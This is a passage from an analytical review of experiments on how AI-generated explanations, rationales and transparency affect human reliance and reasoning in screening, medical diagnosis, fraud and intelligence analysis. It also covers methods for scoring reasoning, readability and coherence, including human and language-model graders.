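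The newest version adds that rationales "substantially" increased wrongful rejections, though Wright gives no figure. A wrongful rejection here means turning down an entry that a panel of experts would have advanced. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone. Judging every condition against the same panel is a fair way to compare them, but the panel's verdicts are opinions about early-stage ideas and cannot establish that a rejected entry would have succeeded. With only four experts, one person's taste could also strongly affect the verdicts.

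The number of wrongful rejections also depends on how many entries the AI rejects. Lane and colleagues chose the 75% threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the entries, as Solve wanted. GPT-4 passed 42% of entries, compared with 68% for unaided screeners. At that rejection rate, anything that makes people comply with the AI's rejections will lead them to reject some good entries. This is a bad tradeoff for Solve, because a wrongful rejection ends an entry's chances, while a wrongful pass only wastes a reviewer's time. A fraud department that loses more from approving a theft than from declining a good customer might accept it.

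### Making the rationale more persuasive

If rationales work through persuasive writing, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 320 lay people online. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half whether a pupil would pass a course. All saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter saw the prediction alone, and the rest also saw a rationale that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

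The researchers expected more persuasive rationales to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44). Reliance did differ, but only the neutral rationale clearly increased it compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance dropped again with the extreme version. The extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. People also took much longer to decide with these texts, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

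A vendor cannot prevent extra reliance just by writing the rationales in a sober tone. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that rationales increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and reliance rises five points on both right and wrong predictions, accuracy rises only two points, which this experiment could easily have missed.

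The rationales did not measurably change how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI, whether they saw only its prediction or also a neutral rationale. That share was lower with mildly persuasive rationales (23%) and extreme ones (24%), but the drop could be due to chance.

### Prose that reads well but does not help

Developers often judge written rationales by whether they are plausible, coherent and easy to understand. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether texts that score well on those measures also help with a task. They had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turn SHAP attributions into prose for a model that forecasts one household's weekly electricity consumption. In an earlier study, automated ratings of such texts had averaged between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5.

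GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also stood in for human readers in the new experiments, so the 2,730 judgements are at best a hint about how an analyst would react. These readers always had the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values, and in most tasks they also had statistics on the forecasting model's usual errors. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct without prose (%) | Correct with prose (%) | Confidence without | Confidence with |
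|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7 | 39.2 | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same task in a separate experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| The same task, with prose about another week | 45.0 | 45.8 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Predict how the forecast changes with an input | 53.3 | 57.9 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge the error after studying earlier examples | 36.4 | 40.5 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
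| Recognise a forecast from sound data | 95.0 | 98.3 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data | 30.0 | 15.0 | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The halving in the last row is the only clear effect on accuracy. Smaller differences mean little, since the same models with the same information scored 41.7% in one experiment and 45.0% in another. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from the written rationale.

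Lukassen and colleagues conclude that prose raises confidence whatever it contains, but their evidence is thin. Real rationales raised confidence in the placebo experiment (p = 0.002), but in the first experiment they had no detectable effect on confidence when added to SHAP values and error statistics (p = 0.62). The effect of placebo rationales, which described the wrong week, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The difference between real and placebo texts was not significant, but that does not establish that the two have the same effect.

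In one experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered past consumption figures to be too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting model on the altered data. The written explanation accurately described how the model had used the figures but left out the fact that they were absurd for the season. Readers given this explanation recognised only 15% of the bad forecasts as unreliable.

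The prose roughly tripled the odds that a reader would call a forecast reliable, whether the data were sound or corrupted. Readers did not become worse at telling good forecasts from bad, but they accepted more of both, which did little harm when the data were sound and a lot when they were corrupted. Similarly, if an intelligence assessment were built on a planted document, a faithful account of how the system used the document could make the assessment look better founded than it is.

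### Whether some formats help

The best evidence that a written rationale can help comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and a short description, typing the diagnosis in their own words. The advice was either a short answer, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possible conditions with a brief comment on each), or a chain of thought that explained step by step how the findings led to one diagnosis.

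| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right (%) | 75 | 65 | 80 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed right advice with sound reasons (%) | 90.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Followed right advice with faulty reasons (%) | 81.2 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Followed wrong advice with sound reasons (%) | 25.0 | 63.3 | No cases |
| Followed wrong advice with faulty reasons (%) | 30.6 | 80.0 | 30.4 |

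In the table, advice given as a ranked list counts as right if the first condition on the list was right. Only the step-by-step format was clearly better than working without AI, and it beat the short answer by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures support a more modest conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its diagnoses, so the radiologists in that group received correct advice on one more case in 20. If nine in ten radiologists follow correct advice, that extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The researchers adjusted for this in a regression, and the step-by-step format still did better (p = 0.016). They also compared the groups on only the cases where all three formats were right or all three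 were wrong. Accuracy on those cases was about 90% with the short answer, 94% with step-by-step reasons and 96% with the list, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most, but those are also the cases where the groups received different advice.

Radiologists also didn't overrule wrong diagnoses more often with step-by-step reasons than with the short answer. They followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasons and between 25% and 31% of the time with the short answer. These figures are rough, because they rest on only four cases for the step-by-step format and five for the short answer. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it at least as often with faulty step-by-step reasons as with sound ones. They seem to have mostly judged the diagnosis and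 paid less attention to the argument for it.

The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so it was not a true output-only condition either. The experiment mostly compares short rationales with long ones.

The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest five named options make the list feel complete, so people stop thinking of others. The list's first choice was also wrong more often than the other advice, and on different cases, which could partly explain the result.

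### Persuasion, saved effort or sensible deference

People might follow an algorithm's recommendation more often when it comes with a rationale, for at least three reasons. The text may persuade them that the recommendation is right. It may save them effort by giving a reason that seems good enough to stop looking. Or they may be deferring sensibly, because the algorithm is usually right and the rationale gives them real evidence that it is right this time.

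Sensible deference explains much of the response to the recommendation itself. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so a radiologist who followed it more often would usually have done better. But sensible deference doesn't explain the rationale's added effect well. At Solve, the additional compliance improved nothing, and in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, at least as much of it was with wrong predictions as with right ones.

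The Solve results are consistent with the rationales persuading people, since the rationales had their effect on matters of opinion, where people have only arguments to rely on. But in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the neutral texts increased reliance more clearly than the extremely persuasive ones. If people are being persuaded, having a reason seems to matter more than how forcefully it is written.

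Lane and colleagues lean towards the explanation that rationales increased reliance by saving people effort. The 2025 working paper by Lane and Boussioux links the added reliance to high cognitive load, and the version that Wright quotes attributes it to people accepting the text instead of checking for themselves. The evidence comes from mouse clicks, which the researchers recorded for most screeners. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on subjective grounds without a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject it too. This link did not appear when GPT-4 gave a rationale, and Lane and colleagues infer that the text saved people from having to search. But total clicks differed only marginally between conditions (p = 0.09), and decision times did not differ, though the countdown left little room for them to. People also chose how much to click, so those who clicked more may have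 differed in other ways.

Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust*, come closer to a test. They found that a model's reasoning, and explanations written after the fact, made people accept its answers more often whether the answers were right or wrong. Only arguments both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The radiologists' ranked list did not give both sides, because it mainly argued for its first choice and against the rest. The finding is evidence against sensible deference as the explanation for why one-sided rationales increase acceptance. It does not show whether they do so by persuading people or by saving them effort, because an opposing argument both weakens the case for the answer and gives people a reason to keep thinking.

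An experiment could test whether analysts follow a recommendation with a written rationale to save effort or because the rationale persuades them. It would plant a false claim in some of the rationales, make the claim easy to disprove by opening the source, and record who opens it. If analysts follow the bad recommendation without opening the source, but stop when the source is already open beside the text, they were saving effort. If they read the source and still follow the recommendation, the rationale has persuaded them.

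Analysts may also have good reason not to open the sources when the algorithm is nearly always right, so the experiment would have to vary the algorithm's accuracy and tell the analysts what it is. Analysts who defer sensibly should open more sources when told the algorithm is wrong 40% of the time than when told it is wrong 5% of the time. If they open equally few in both cases, they are relying on the rationale instead of making a check they ought to have made.

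## How reasoning, readability and coherence are scored

Researchers can score what an analyst writes even when nobody knows the right answer. A reasoning score rates how well the analyst's stated evidence and argument support the conclusion. Readability is how easy the text is to read, and researchers usually compute it from sentence and word length. Coherence is how well the parts of the text connect and agree.

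A text can score well on reasoning, readability or coherence and badly on another of the three. A conspiracy theory may be readable and coherent because its author has left out whatever doesn't fit, while a careful assessment full of caveats can be hard to read. In 2021 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, asked outside experts how to measure the reasoning in analytic reports, including how well a report covers the key evidence on both sides, evaluates that evidence and draws inferences from it. It also asked how each proposed method would distinguish good reasoning from good writing.

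### The US tradecraft standards

The standards that US agencies use go back to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a revision of that directive, contains nine tradecraft standards. A report should:

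1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty of its main judgements
3. distinguish information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements
4. assess plausible alternatives
5. be relevant to the customer and address the implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether its judgements have changed since earlier reports
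8. make accurate judgements
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where they help

The ICD 203 standard on argument covers relevant evidence, coherent reasoning, unambiguous language and internal consistency in a single rating. A reasoning score based on ICD 203 therefore partly measures coherence and clarity of writing, and an explanation could raise the score by improving either one.

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, shows how the third standard applies to an analyst using an AI tool. A surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way up a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. If the tool summarises this only as driving "evasively", it has replaced information with a judgement. An analyst who repeats the word as a fact breaks the standard, but a rater who sees only the finished report may not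 notice.

ODNI's raters use a 26-page Rating Scale, described in detail by van Gelder (2019) in *the odni rating scale issues abound*. For each standard, they choose poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) and write a comment. For accuracy, they instead choose "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". These labels describe how the report states a judgement, since a rater usually can't know whether a forecast will come true. Two raters assess each report and can agree on a joint verdict, which a third person then checks.

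The Rating Scale has no rule for combining its ratings. Adding the eight numerical ratings gives a maximum of 24, and a report with terrible logic and full marks elsewhere would get 21. Multiplying them would give that report zero, but it would also give zero to a well-argued report without a useful chart. Van Gelder prefers a rule that no report is excellent overall unless its logic is excellent. An experiment on explanations can avoid much of the problem by reporting the rating for argument separately.

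### How far raters agree

A reasoning score should depend on the report, not on who marks it. One way to check this is to count how often two raters agree, but some of that agreement can be luck. If two people judged whether the reasoning in each of 100 reports was sound, they would agree on some reports even if both were guessing.

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 70 | 10 |
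| Rater A: unsound | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 reports. But each of them calls 80% of the reports sound, so if they handed out those verdicts at random they would still agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of chance-corrected agreement, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

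$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.38$$

If each rater had called only half the reports sound, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.6.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for reports by cybersecurity analysts, and correcting for chance agreement matters here. Two experienced people applied the checklist to ten real reports and agreed on whether the report met the requirement for more than 60% of the items. If each had judged about half the items satisfied, 60% agreement would be a kappa of only 0.2.

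For scores with many possible values, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. It is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than differences between raters, and it normally runs from 0 to 1. By convention, a value under 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or more is good.

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 raters score the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters were humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays and two hours of training on a slightly simplified Rating Scale. The researchers left out the standard on changes since earlier reports because there were no earlier reports. The intraclass correlation was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness or carelessness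 partly cancels another's.

Unreliable scores make it easy to miss a real effect of explanations. The number of reports an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the reliability of the scores, so using one rater per report instead of three requires about two-thirds more reports. Dropping an irrelevant standard from the scale can help as much as adding raters. When Marcoci and colleagues removed the rating for visual material, agreement among three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost the same as with six raters using the full scale.

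Training may also help raters agree, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found an intraclass correlation of 0.29 among students who had only read the Rating Scale, and 0.61 among students who had also spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report in small groups. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The trained students were given the reports on which the untrained students had disagreed most. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, and would have shrunk with new raters whether or not they were trained. Even after training, raters disagreed substantially about sources, accuracy and logic.

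Raters can agree more closely on a narrower task. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), two trained raters scored the reasons people gave when reporting illegal content online, using four five-point scales, including one for depth of reasoning. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from about 0.67 to 0.82.

Raters may also agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. The 15 raters in the 2019 experiment complained of "box-ticking", because the scale gave marks for including a feature, not for its quality. One felt it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another described reports that scored highly without answering the question. More encouragingly, the trained students' scores correlated at 0.61 with ratings by researchers who knew the problems well.

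None of this shows that reports with high scores contain better predictions. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that tradecraft norms are based more on the common sense of influential insiders than on tests, and that some current practices could be making analysis worse.

### Two readability formulas

Readability scores have no problem of agreement, because two computers with the same counting rules will always produce the same number. Robert Gunning's Fog index, from 1952, is

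$$\text{Fog}=0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+100\times\frac{\text{complex words}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

A complex word has three or more syllables. Gunning excluded proper names, compounds of easy words, and verbs that reach three syllables only through an ending such as -ed or -es. The result estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, so a lower number means an easier text. On Rudolf Flesch's Reading Ease scale, from 1948, a higher number means an easier text:

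$$\text{Reading Ease}=206.835-1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Suppose a fraud analyst writes this:

> The customer opened her account this morning and immediately ordered two watches for delivery to an address in another city. Because a known criminal gave the same address last year, the two obviously belong to the same gang. We recommend that the retailer refuse the purchase, block the account and send the details to the police.

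An editor then makes it easier to read:

> The customer opened her account this morning. She immediately ordered two watches for delivery to an address in another city. A known criminal gave the same address last year. So the two clearly belong to the same gang. The retailer should refuse the purchase, block the account and send all the details to the police.

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
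| Words | 60 | 60 |
| Sentences | 3 | 5 |
| Complex words | 9 | 6 |
| Syllables | 100 | 91 |
| Fog index | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| Reading Ease | 45.5 | 66.3 |

The Fog index is 0.4 × (20 + 15) = 14 for the original and 0.4 × (12 + 10) = 8.8 for the edited text, which means the edited text requires about five fewer years of schooling by this measure. But the argument in both texts is that two people belong to the same gang because they share an address, with no evidence to support that inference. The address could be a block of flats, or the criminal could have moved out. A rater should give both texts the same low score for argument.

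Better reasoning can even make a text harder to read. Suppose the analyst replaces the sentence about the gang in the edited text with "It is possible that the two of them belong to a single gang, but the address may be an apartment building with many unconnected residents." This makes the argument much better but raises the Fog index from 8.8 to 11.3. An analyst under pressure to write readably could lower the index again by deleting the words that express doubt.

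The formulas also don't depend on word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence would leave the scores unchanged, even though the text would no longer make sense.

### Measures of coherence

The most direct way to measure coherence is to ask people whether each part of a text follows from what came before and whether any parts conflict. Human raters can notice contradictions between passages that are pages apart. But specialists may fill gaps in the text from their own knowledge without realising it, and raters who like the conclusion may forgive a jump in the argument. Coherence ratings need the same checks on agreement between raters as reasoning ratings do.

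An easier way is to measure how much neighbouring sentences overlap, for example by counting the pairs of adjacent sentences that share a noun. In the original text above, the first two sentences share "address" and the last two share no noun, so one pair in two overlaps. In the edited text, only the second and third sentences share a noun, so one pair in four overlaps. The edit halves the coherence score, although both versions make the same connections. A count of shared nouns leaves out pronouns, such as the "she" that refers to the customer in the edited text.

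More elaborate software represents each sentence as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then calculates how similar neighbouring sentences are. This can connect "buyer" with "customer". But similar sentences can contradict each other, as "The address is a private house" and "The address is not a private house" do. The similarity also doesn't depend on the direction of the argument, because reversing the order of the sentences leaves each one with the same neighbours.

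Many researchers now use language models to grade coherence, because the models can check a text for contradictions and missing steps. However, the models do not always separate coherence from other qualities. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded reasoning by language models for coherence, for faithfulness (meaning consistency without hidden shortcuts) and for how much each step contributed to the solution. These three grades correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. The qualities may go together in such texts, but with correlations that high, a separate grade for coherence adds almost no information. The grade for factual grounding was more distinct, correlating with the others at 0.35 to 0.61.

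### Language models as graders of reasoning

A research team that can't afford three human raters for every report may want a language model to score the reasoning as well, but the model might reward good prose instead. *DREAM* (2026) tested this by planting circular arguments and unsupported claims in reports while keeping them fluent and well structured. An existing automated measure scored the flawed reports only about 9% lower on average, and it often scored a flawed report above the sound one. A new measure, built to examine the reasoning, scored the flawed reports about 40% lower. Its developers tested it on flaws they had planted themselves, so it may do less well on the mistakes analysts actually make. Still, the two measures differed so much that knowing a language model graded the reports tells a reader little about how good the grades are.

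Developers can also tell the grader what to ignore. *ReportLogic* (2026) instructs a model to compare two reports on eight aspects of their logic, ignoring factual accuracy and writing style. This instruction is sensible, but people also find it hard to follow. Human raters using the Rating Scale are told to disregard writing style too, and one of the 15 objected that wording and punctuation can change what an argument means.

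Language models used as graders may also favour text written by machines. *From Facts to Insights* (Goldsack, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared J.P. Morgan analysts' reports on companies' earnings calls with reports written by GPT-4. Three finance postgraduates preferred the analysts' reports 83% of the time. They liked the specific forecasts and thorough treatment of risks. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each language model preferred the machine-written report.

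| Grader | Machine-written report shown first | Analyst's report shown first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 71 |
| Gemini-pro | 88 | 100 |
| Mistral-medium | 92 | 17 |

Mistral-medium mostly chose whichever report came first. GPT-4 may have favoured the machine-written reports because they resembled its own style, but Gemini-pro, which had not written them, favoured them just as heavily. Ease of reading alone does not explain the preference, because the machine-written reports were harder to read. They scored at university level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses the same two inputs as Reading Ease, while the analysts' reports scored at seventh-grade level. All three graders are now old, so the size of the bias could be quite different in current models.

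GPT-4's ratings agreed more closely with the postgraduates' when Goldsack and colleagues asked narrower questions, such as how insightfully a report covered management's expectations. The average correlation was then 0.51. But GPT-4 had written every report in that test, so the test could not detect a preference for machine-written text.

*Mind2Report* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. Its automated scores for quality, reliability and coverage correlated strongly with financial analysts' ratings of 50 reports. However, a grader that can rank good reports above bad ones may still miss the small difference in reasoning that an experiment on explanations might produce. Practitioners who saw a language model apply the cybersecurity checklist called the model's feedback "largely superficial". Okada and colleagues say that their system came closer to the judgement of veterans when it turned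 each checklist item into specific points to confirm, such as whether the timing of suspicious traffic matched a maintenance notice.

Before relying on a language model's scores, researchers should have people score a sample of the same reports. They should also deliberately add flaws to some reports. If the model compares reports in pairs, they should show it each pair in both orders.

### Hiding the condition from raters

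A rater who expects explanations to help may score a report more generously if they know the analyst had them. So raters should not know which condition a report came from, and they should receive the reports in random order.

Keeping raters unaware of the condition is hard when the report reveals it. An analyst who writes that "address mismatch contributed 30 points" has obviously seen a feature attribution. Researchers can delete such phrases, but this would damage the argument they want to score if the phrase is the analyst's main evidence. They can at least ask raters to guess the condition after scoring. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the scores may partly reflect what raters expected.

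Using a language model as the grader does not remove the problem, even if its input omits each report's experimental condition. If the model gives higher scores to machine-written prose, analysts who copied sentences from the algorithm's written rationale will score higher for that reason alone.

### Copied reasons

Human raters can be misled by copying too. Suppose two fraud reviewers think equally hard about the same purchase. One saw only the score and writes, "High score, looks wrong, decline." The other had a written rationale and pastes it in, "This order is suspicious because a day-old account is sending goods to an address unconnected with the card." The pasted sentence cites evidence and connects it to a conclusion, so a rater will score it higher. It may also be more useful to the report's readers. But the higher score isn't evidence that the second reviewer reasoned better.

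Software can measure how much of a report repeats the explanation word for word, but it will miss paraphrases, which an analyst can get from a language model in seconds. Raters who have the explanation can look for borrowed reasons and give credit only for what the analyst added. If they have it only for some reports, they will know which analysts saw it. Researchers can prevent this by giving raters the explanation for every case, including those where the analyst never saw it.

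Researchers can also separately score the parts of a report that the explanation could not have supplied. Under ICD 203, analysts should include plausible alternatives, contrary evidence and signs that would change the judgement. A feature attribution contains no alternative hypotheses, so an analyst who assesses more alternatives after seeing one did not copy them from the attribution. This works less well for written rationales, which can include a paragraph on alternatives that an analyst could paste into the report.

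## Whether explanations improve analysts' reasoning

An explanation can improve an analyst's understanding of a model without improving their reasoning about the case. A fraud reviewer who knows exactly how a model produced a score may still misjudge whether the buyer is a thief.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between what the right answer is, what the model's answer is, and whether the two differ. Software computes an explanation from the model, so on its own the explanation carries information only about the model's answer. They argue formally that explanations can improve people's understanding of the case, or of the model's errors, only if those people already know something about the subject. In their experiments, people agreed with the model more often when they could not use their own intuitions, and also when the explanation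 matched their intuitions.

This argument concerns models that predict an answer. Many analysts also use tools that search for information, and with these an analyst may misread the case because she misunderstands the system. Suppose she thinks it is as likely as not that two suspects know each other. If they do, the tool has a 60% chance of finding the link, because it searches only a few steps out. It finds nothing. An analyst who believes the search was exhaustive will rule the link out, but its probability is still

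$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.29$$

A sentence on the screen saying how far the search goes would be an example of process transparency, and it could keep the analyst from dropping a good hypothesis.

### Ten analysts and one firearms case

In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) tested process transparency with a search tool of this kind. They recruited ten working analysts from the UK's police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service, all with at least three years in a role that involved network analysis. In the scenario, based on a real investigation, an unidentified phone had sent the message "I'll buy the gun" to Dan Govey, a criminal with links to an organised crime group. Each analyst had to form a plausible hypothesis about who owned the phone. The evidence could not confirm any answer,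 but the researchers expected most analysts to favour Paul Richards, who had connections to both the phone and the group.

The analysts investigated by putting questions in ordinary English to a system called Pan. Its developers had designed it around 658 questions inferred from four experienced analysts' accounts of past investigations. For this experiment, they limited it to ten functions, with searches at three levels of complexity. The simplest searches found direct associations, such as the vehicles a person owns. A question about "connections" returned the shortest path between two people or things, if that path had no more than three steps. The most complex searches looked for similar people or things, using patterns and grouping rules that changed with the input.

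Pan displayed each answer to all ten analysts as a network graph, which served as an explanation of the data. Five of them could also read descriptions of the goals and limits of each process Pan had used. Because of the pandemic, the sessions took place by video call, and analysts spoke their questions to a researcher who operated Pan for them.

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong transcribed 371 remarks and sorted the relevant ones by whether they showed understanding or misunderstanding of either the system or the scenario. They converted these counts into rates per ten minutes and also counted delays of more than three minutes between questions. They then tested five predictions.

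| Prediction for analysts with process transparency | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|
| More understanding of the system | 0.042 |
| Less misunderstanding of the system | 0.005 |
| Fewer long delays | 0.009 |
| More understanding of the scenario | 0.485 |
| Less misunderstanding of the scenario | 0.364 |

The first three results are significant at the 0.05 level, and the two about the scenario are far from significant. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported. Both groups asked roughly the same number of questions, but the group with transparency finished sooner.

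The transcripts contain the best evidence that a hidden limit can distort an analyst's reasoning. A2, an analyst who worked without transparency, decided that "the only connection" was through Govey knowing Richards, called this a red herring, and proposed disregarding Susan Leech, another person in the network. But Richards and Govey had other connections, which A2 overlooked after misunderstanding the limits of Pan's search. A3, who also worked without transparency, assumed that a question about "connections" would return every indirect link, and discounted a key suspect as a result.

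A4, who had transparency, first made a similar mistake, assuming that if Pan found no path, none existed. Ten seconds later, after reading the description of the search, A4 said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right." A4 then looked for other links that the search might have missed.

### Whether transparency improved their reasoning

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong conclude that transparency improved analysts' ability to reason about the data and form hypotheses. Their statistics support a narrower conclusion, that analysts who could read about the system misunderstood it less and stalled less often.

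The measures of scenario understanding mostly captured whether analysts read the graph correctly, for example by noticing that Susan owned a phone. When an analyst misjudged the evidence because they had misunderstood a search, as A2 did, the researchers counted the mistake as a misunderstanding of the system. The two null results therefore do not show that transparency left reasoning unchanged. They are also very imprecise, because with five people in each group, a test like this reliably detects only very large differences, of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. Raters could have measured reasoning directly by scoring the ten hypotheses with a rubric like those used for intelligence reports.

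The higher rate of system understanding is partly to be expected, because the researchers gave one group descriptions of the system and then counted correct remarks about it. Measuring remarks per ten minutes also favours analysts who finish sooner. An analyst who makes six correct remarks in 20 minutes scores 3, while one who makes six in 30 minutes scores 2. Finishing sooner can't explain the lower rate of misunderstanding, because it would have raised that rate.

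All five tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. This is hard to justify because the researchers themselves cite concerns that transparency could harm insight by giving people more to process. With two-tailed tests, the three significant p-values would double to 0.084, 0.010 and 0.018. Running five tests also increases the chance of a false positive. If the 0.05 threshold is divided by five to correct for this, only the two-tailed result for misunderstanding the system survives, right at the new threshold of 0.01.

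One researcher ran every session to make sure Pan was equally easy for everyone to use. But the researcher knew which analysts had transparency, talked to them between questions and decided when to start asking for a hypothesis. Small differences in prompting could have changed both the delays and what the analysts said. The researchers followed careful rules to sort the remarks, but they do not mention a second person sorting them without knowing which analysts had transparency.

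The five analysts without transparency also saw the network graphs, so they were not an output-only group. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of process transparency, but it provides no evidence on whether the graphs helped, or whether a feature attribution or written rationale would.

The transcripts therefore support the case for process transparency more strongly than the p-values do. A4 changed their mind within seconds of reading about a specific limit, and A2 and A3 made mistakes that the same information could have prevented. These cases are good evidence that process transparency can help, but they don't show how often it does. According to Hepenstal's doctoral thesis, *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis* (2023), a further study validated the findings. The thesis is under embargo until February 2028, so outsiders can't yet check how.

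### A counter-terrorism study

A larger study of working professionals began in July 2026 as a master's dissertation at Brunel University of London. *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (Akue, 2026), which the UK's College of Policing lists among its research projects, describes a plan to recruit at least 120 people with experience in law enforcement or intelligence, including intelligence analysts, fraud analysts and investigators.

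Participants read a deliberately ambiguous counter-terrorism case over three screens. The suspect's online searches, finances, associates, travel and purchases each contain a possible warning sign with a plausible innocent explanation. A control group gets no AI. The other four groups, in a two-by-two design, also see a simulated risk score, with percentages for the model's accuracy and for the action it suggests. The College's listing does not name the two factors, but they appear to be the stated accuracy and the suggested action. Participants make a decision and briefly describe their reasoning. Akue also wants to know whether people feel less responsible for a decision when an AI seems to have already resolved the uncertainty.

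Akue's question about responsibility is useful because participants in the used-car experiment by Matschak and colleagues never had to justify their valuations. The dissertation was due in September 2026, and no results have appeared publicly. With about 24 people per group, comparing two groups could easily miss a difference smaller than 0.8 standard deviations. The design also has no group that sees reasons for the score, so the results could show how a score affects reasoning but not what an explanation adds.

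### Wrong reasons for right advice

An algorithm's advice can be right while its explanation is wrong, especially if a language model wrote the explanation. Measures of over-reliance don't detect this problem, because following the advice leads to a correct decision. But an analyst who learns a bad rule from the explanation may apply it to the next case.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 lay people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first classified six pictures alone. For the next twelve, each person got either no help, GPT-4o's answer alone, its answer with a correct explanation, or its answer with a wrong explanation. GPT-4o's answers were always right. The wrong explanations mentioned things visible in the picture but described a different style. Finally, everyone classified six more pictures alone and described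 each style in their own words.

The researchers used ChatGPT to score these descriptions for correctness. Its scores agreed well with those of two human coders (intraclass correlation 0.755). The table gives percentages.

| | No AI | Answer only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help | 60.8 | 87.9 | 92.5 | 86.0 |
| Accuracy alone afterwards | 51.3 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 63.3 |
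| Reasoning score | 57.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 54.6 |

People who saw wrong explanations scored lower on reasoning than people who saw only the answers (p = 0.046 after correcting for multiple comparisons). They also scored lower than people who saw correct explanations or had no AI, but chance could explain both differences (p = 0.10 and p = 0.24).

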